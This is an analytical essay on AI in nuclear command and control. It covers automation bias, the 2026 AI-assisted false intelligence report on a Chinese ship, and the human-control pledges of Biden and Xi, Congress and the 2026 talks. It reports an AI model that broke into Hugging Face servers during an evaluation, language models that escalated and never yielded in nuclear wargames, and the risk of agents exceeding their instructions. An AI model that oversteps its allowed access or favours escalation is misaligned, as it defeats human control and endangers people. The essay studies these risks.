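*Automation Bias*, published by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in 1998, reports one of the best-known experiments on how people respond to automated advice. Twenty-five airline pilots flew a simulator in which the automated display at one point announced an engine fire that no other instrument confirmed. Every pilot who received the false warning shut the engine down, although the pilots said in a questionnaire that such a message would not be enough on its own. About two-thirds of them later remembered seeing other signs of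 fire that had not been there. These false memories are the most troubling finding for NC3, where a second, independent reading is the main defence against a false alarm.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could revise their answers after advice from an AI or a human analyst. Those with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and this effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Training therefore seems able to reduce automation bias. However, the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, whereas the pilots in the simulator were trained professionals.

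Another question is what a model would advise. Singer cites a King's College London study from February 2026 in which language models "reached for the nuclear trigger" in 95% of simulated crises. Kenneth Payne's study had three leading models play the heads of opposing nuclear powers. Payne found that full strategic attacks were rare, so the 95% is not a rate of all-out nuclear war, but no model ever chose to give way to its opponent. Futurism describes an earlier simulation by Stanford researchers in which an unmodified version of OpenAI's GPT-4 justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it."

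Nobody proposes to give a chatbot the president's role, and a model may act differently in a game than when it analyses a real crisis. These studies have a narrower relevance to decision support, because a model that tends towards escalation may also favour it in the options it presents. A hurried reader with some automation bias would struggle to notice this.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

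In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. It was false, and AI had helped to produce it. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, sets out the sequence:

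1. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which then went round the military.
4. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel got ready to board, and aircraft took off.
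5. Officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation.

CNN relied on four anonymous sources, two of whom described the boarding party. It could not find out what the ship was really carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst with finding the problem. That is probably a garbled version of the same story, because both Schuler and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) say officials caught an error in an analyst's work.

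The planned operation was a conventional boarding at sea, and its only nuclear element was the supposed cargo. No early-warning sensor was involved and nobody was considering a nuclear strike, so this was not an NC3 failure. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", and Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, writes that the incident could have led to human extinction. That would have required the boarding to go ahead, China to respond with force, and the fighting to become nuclear. American intelligence made a similar mistake without AI in 1993, when it accused the Chinese ship *Yinhe* of taking chemical-weapon ingredients to Iran. The US Navy followed the ship for weeks, an inspection found nothing, and the result was a diplomatic humiliation.

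The incident is nevertheless a nearly ideal test of Shanahan's argument. In September 2025, some months earlier, he had warned about generative AI entering an assessment from outside the nuclear system without attribution. People were present at every step of the incident, and Biddle stresses that the error happened "under direct human supervision". The familiar format seems to have made readers trust the contents. According to CNN, the military has no single standard for verifying AI output. A rule requiring disclosure of AI use might have led someone to check the contents sooner.

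Returning to the original evidence saved the operation, and there was time to do it because a ship moves slowly. A president with six minutes could compare a satellite warning with a radar warning, because NORAD has built that check into the system, but could not re-examine the intelligence that had persuaded everyone the week before that an attack was likely. False reports of this kind are therefore most dangerous before any missiles appear, when the reports shape how people will read an ambiguous warning.

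### "Skynet Day"

Biddle thinks that talk of rogue machines distracts from errors like this one, but two months before CNN's report, a machine had in some sense gone rogue. Fatimah (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* that the break-in at Hugging Face that gave rise to the name "Skynet Day" happened during what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called an "evaluation of our models". Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, told his colleagues to remember it as "the first true AI safety incident". Biddle notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have since disclosed more break-ins during tests.

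Kellman and Bahr (2026), in *James Cameron tried to warn us*, say that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand". Biddle compares the tests to a guided missile that veers off course after people have launched it, and objects to concluding from them that computers have bad intentions. He is right that the break-in is no evidence of malice or self-awareness, but a system can cause harm without either. A system that pursues its assigned task by means its makers never intended, and would have forbidden, already behaves like Skynet in a way that Lohn and Geist could reasonably set aside in 2018. Some specialists still leave out more general systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command Control Communications* (2025) deliberately covers only narrow AI, a limit that was sensible for the tools then in use but is less so now.

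For nuclear systems, the break-in weakens the assumption that software with an advisory role will stay within it. That assumption is fairly safe for a program that can only sort radar signals, but much less safe for an AI agent, a system that takes actions on its own across several networks. Shanahan wrote ten months before the break-in that such agents pose "enormous risks to nuclear operations", and that it is far harder to enforce what an agent must not do than to direct it towards a task. An agent that Strategic Command used to gather intelligence or route messages would need access to many systems to be useful, and that access would determine how much damage it could do if it exceeded its instructions. The break-in does not show that an AI could launch a missile. Producing a valid launch order and having crews carry it out is very different from breaking into a company's servers, and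 nothing in the reports suggests that the model attempted anything of the kind.

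## The 2024 Biden–Xi statement on human control of nuclear weapons

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, on the sidelines of a Pacific economic summit and in the same month that General Cotton promised his headquarters would never have a WOPR. According to the official White House summary, the two presidents affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to ...". The summary does not elaborate, and its next sentence, on developing military AI prudently, does not mention nuclear weapons.

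The two governments published separate accounts instead of a joint document, and Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* reprints both. In the Chinese account, the presidents "stressed" the need for human control, where the American one has "affirmed", and the sentence on prudence is missing. A day later, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, used "affirmed" and included the point about prudence. The differences therefore probably mean little, and the words about human control are identical in all three texts.

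Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the United States and China had never made this statement together before. China had never made it at all, according to The Public's Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). In the White House transcript of his briefing, Sullivan said he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI. He was worried about the long term, if two nuclear powers with advanced AI could agree on "basically anything in those spaces" only with great difficulty or not at all. He called human control "a good place to start". When asked, he said he had no assurance that the incoming Trump administration would follow through.

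### How the sentence came about

In ChinaTalk's 2026 podcast conversation *Nukes and AI*, two former officials describe the statement's origins. Pranay Vaddi was senior director for arms control on Biden's National Security Council. Chris McGuire worked on nuclear policy at the State Department, and later for a national commission on AI and at the White House.

The commission, led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, recommended in 2021 that the United States restrict the use of AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. That summer McGuire suggested that the government publicly say it would not use AI for this purpose. He remembers Pentagon officials finding the idea weird and asking why anyone would do such a thing. A related commitment still went into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the government's main statement of nuclear policy, almost because the Pentagon had "bigger fish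 to fry". Britain and France made a similar pledge that year. American officials then spent a couple of years seeking one from China, which McGuire says is rarely willing to say anything about nuclear policy.

It is unclear why China changed its position. At Sullivan's briefing, a reporter said that Beijing had recently refused to sign a document from a conference in Seoul, and described the document as ruling out AI in nuclear launches. Sullivan replied only that the two countries now had an agreement they had lacked a year earlier.

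"I wouldn't call it an agreement," Vaddi told ChinaTalk, though he considered it a win to get the same sentence into both governments' readouts. His description is more accurate, because the presidents affirmed the need for human control without taking on any obligation.

The comparison to Skynet comes from the podcast. Neither government's account of the Lima meeting mentions Skynet, and neither did Sullivan. The podcast transcript attributes both mentions to Vaddi, who had by then left the government for MIT and Sandia, a national laboratory that works on nuclear weapons. He said he was speaking only for himself. He first brings up Skynet and *WarGames* alongside Perimeter to show that the problem is not new.

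In his second mention of Skynet, Vaddi imagines a war some thirty years from now in which the president approves a strike plan and autonomous weapons already in the region then attack their targets without anyone approving each strike. He calls this "the Skynet conversation we really want to have" and adds that no American nuclear delivery system has this kind of autonomy today.

The Lima sentence would not clearly forbid what Vaddi describes, because a president would have made the original decision. It would forbid what Congress does in *Terminator 2*, where the law that funds Skynet removes human decisions from strategic defence. But it does not address the other two fears that Skynet evokes. It would allow an AI with aims of its own to advise a president, and it would allow the use of a system that nobody could stop once the president had given the order.

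### What "human control" covers

The earlier pledges were broader:

- **The Nuclear Posture Review (2022)** promises a human in the loop for every action "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons.
- **The American, British and French pledge (2022)**, in a United Nations working paper that Shanahan quotes, promises "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing such decisions.
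- **The Lima statement (2024)** covers only the decision itself.

The word "informing" matters because a false attack on a warning screen or a misleading list of options would affect the information the president receives, and the Lima sentence covers neither. The shorter wording may have been needed to get China's consent, though nobody involved has said so. The longer wording was also dropped from a State Department declaration on responsible military AI. Shanahan notes that it appeared in a draft, but that the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

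McGuire expects AI to improve early warning and detection greatly, and he never wanted to keep it out of warning systems. He complains that people misstate the principle as "no AI in NC3", which he calls "profoundly wrong". The 2022 wording would also permit AI in warning systems, as long as a person took part in each critical action. That requirement offers limited protection, since a false, AI-assisted report about a Chinese ship spread through the American military in 2026 even though people took part at every step.

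None of the texts defines human control, and the Lima sentence provides no way to settle a dispute about what complies. A president who has two minutes to choose from three options prepared by software is in control in some sense. The Lima sentence does seem to rule out Lowther's 2019 proposal. Under that proposal, the AI would judge whether an attack had begun and which response to order, so whether the country used nuclear weapons on a given day would depend on the machine. Lowther could argue that the proposal complies because the president would approve the list of responses before any attack, but that reading is strained.

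The sentence also does not mention AI, although it appears in a paragraph about AI. This is an advantage, since a pledge limited to AI might not apply to a system like Perimeter, which follows fixed rules. According to most accounts, officers in a bunker send Perimeter's final launch order. If so, the system would probably comply with the Lima wording, though the case would be weaker if the officers merely follow a checklist. The fully automatic version that some Soviet witnesses described would not comply, unless switching the system on counts as the decision to use nuclear weapons.

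Perimeter would fit the 2022 wording less well, because it can look for explosions and check its links to the General Staff without human involvement, and both steps are critical to informing what happens next.

Russia has not joined any of these pledges and appears to be the only one of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty that has not promised human control. McGuire thinks an automated system might suit Russia better than the United States, because Moscow trusts its forces less to carry out a launch order, particularly if an attack has killed the leadership. The fear of losing the leadership explains Perimeter better than distrust of the forces does, because the system gives launch authority to a few officers on duty.

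### A promise that costs little

In an early reaction, *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, Nover called the statement a big victory for Biden. A more cautious commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, called it the one notable development in an American readout that largely repeated the previous year's. Nover's headline overstates the agreement, because China only agreed that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. China can still put AI in the systems that warn its leaders, plan attacks and guide missiles.

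Arguably, the promise changed nothing, because neither side intended to let a machine decide. Sullivan came close to conceding this, and the Pentagon's puzzlement in 2021 also suggests it. Each country would also struggle to tell if the other broke its word. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* notes that countries may have no means of verifying human control of each other's weapons. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether an officer or a program makes the decision inside a command post. Vaddi says that putting the statement into practice would require each side to understand how the other uses AI in its forces, which both keep secret.

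The promise also has few drawbacks, which is a good reason to make it. McGuire points out that leaving the first decision to the president has little downside for the United States beyond "a very stressful few minutes", since the country has planned extensively for an attack on its leaders. He says automation would add substantial risk for minimal benefit.

It is also easier to rule something out before a government wants it. Lowther and McGiffin were still calling for a dead hand in 2024, and the surveys by Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that automation can make a nuclear threat more effective, so a government might one day want to automate. Shanahan thinks states will become more likely to put AI directly into nuclear command if no agreement or norm discourages them. He adds that merely suspecting a rival of reducing human oversight could be destabilising. The statement cannot be verified,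 so it will not remove that suspicion, but it gives later negotiators wording that China has already accepted.

On balance, the statement was worth making, though it does not address the risks of using AI to support decisions. Shanahan finds the consensus encouraging but complains that it "overshadows" this harder problem.

### What Congress enacted

Five weeks after the Lima meeting, a provision on human control also entered American law, in the annual defence act for the 2025 fiscal year. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) linked the provision to the position Biden and Xi had taken. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the text in its entry *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* and dates the act's enactment to 23 December 2024.

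Section 1638 expresses the "sense of Congress", a formal opinion, that AI could strengthen early-warning networks and strategic communications if the military takes particular care. It also states a policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on the use of nuclear weapons.

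The campaign group Encode helped develop the provision. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* calls Section 1638 the first American policy on AI in NC3 and says that it ensures human control over the final authorisation. Both claims are too strong, because the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already promised a human in the loop, and Section 1638 contains no prohibition, penalty or procedure for checking compliance.

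Vaddi reads "positive human actions" as covering more than the president's own actions. If a president delegated some decisions to a commander in the field, that commander would also have to act in person. He thinks the law goes further here than either the 2022 review or the Lima statement. It does go further than the Lima statement, which does not cover execution. His comparison with the review is more doubtful, because the review already covered execution. It also covered the information behind a decision, which Section 1638 leaves out of its list of safeguards.

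Despite Sullivan's lack of assurances, the Trump administration seems to have kept the basic position. Vaddi cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said that a human must remain in the loop for any decision to use nuclear weapons, and that nobody was considering a change.

### The 2026 talks

Trump and Xi discussed AI again at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, where the two countries agreed to talk about safety protocols, according to To Vima. Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on AI, with its next session due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs.

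Nothing on the September list concerns AI in nuclear command. The incident channel could still help a government explain alarming behavior by its AI system before the other side assumed an attack. But Xinhua's list does not define an AI incident, so it is unclear whether a military error would qualify.

Stan (2026) reported in *‘Always under human control’* that the Chinese account of the September talks already used the phrase "always under human control" about AI in general. Xi made the same point when he met Trump again in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

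The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). SI, short for "super intelligence", is the administration's preferred name for AI. Bessent added that both sides agreed that "no major military operation" should start without human involvement. No written statement from the talks contains this agreement, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how it would work.

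Bessent's version is broader than the Lima statement because it covers conventional as well as nuclear operations. It is also weaker, because it describes humans only as "involved" in decisions that the AI makes, whereas the presidents at Lima wanted humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons. An officer who watches a system choose a target, and could in theory object, would count as involved. Bessent was speaking off the cuff, so his wording may not matter much, but there is no official text to correct it.

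In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin put their names to a written statement on nuclear risks, which Xinhua published in full as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The three leaders reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The declaration does not mention AI or human control, though the United States and China had accepted the Lima sentence two years earlier.

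As of early December 2026, Trump and Xi are due to meet again mid-month at the G20 summit in Miami. The three-way dialogue includes Russia, so it may matter more for Perimeter.
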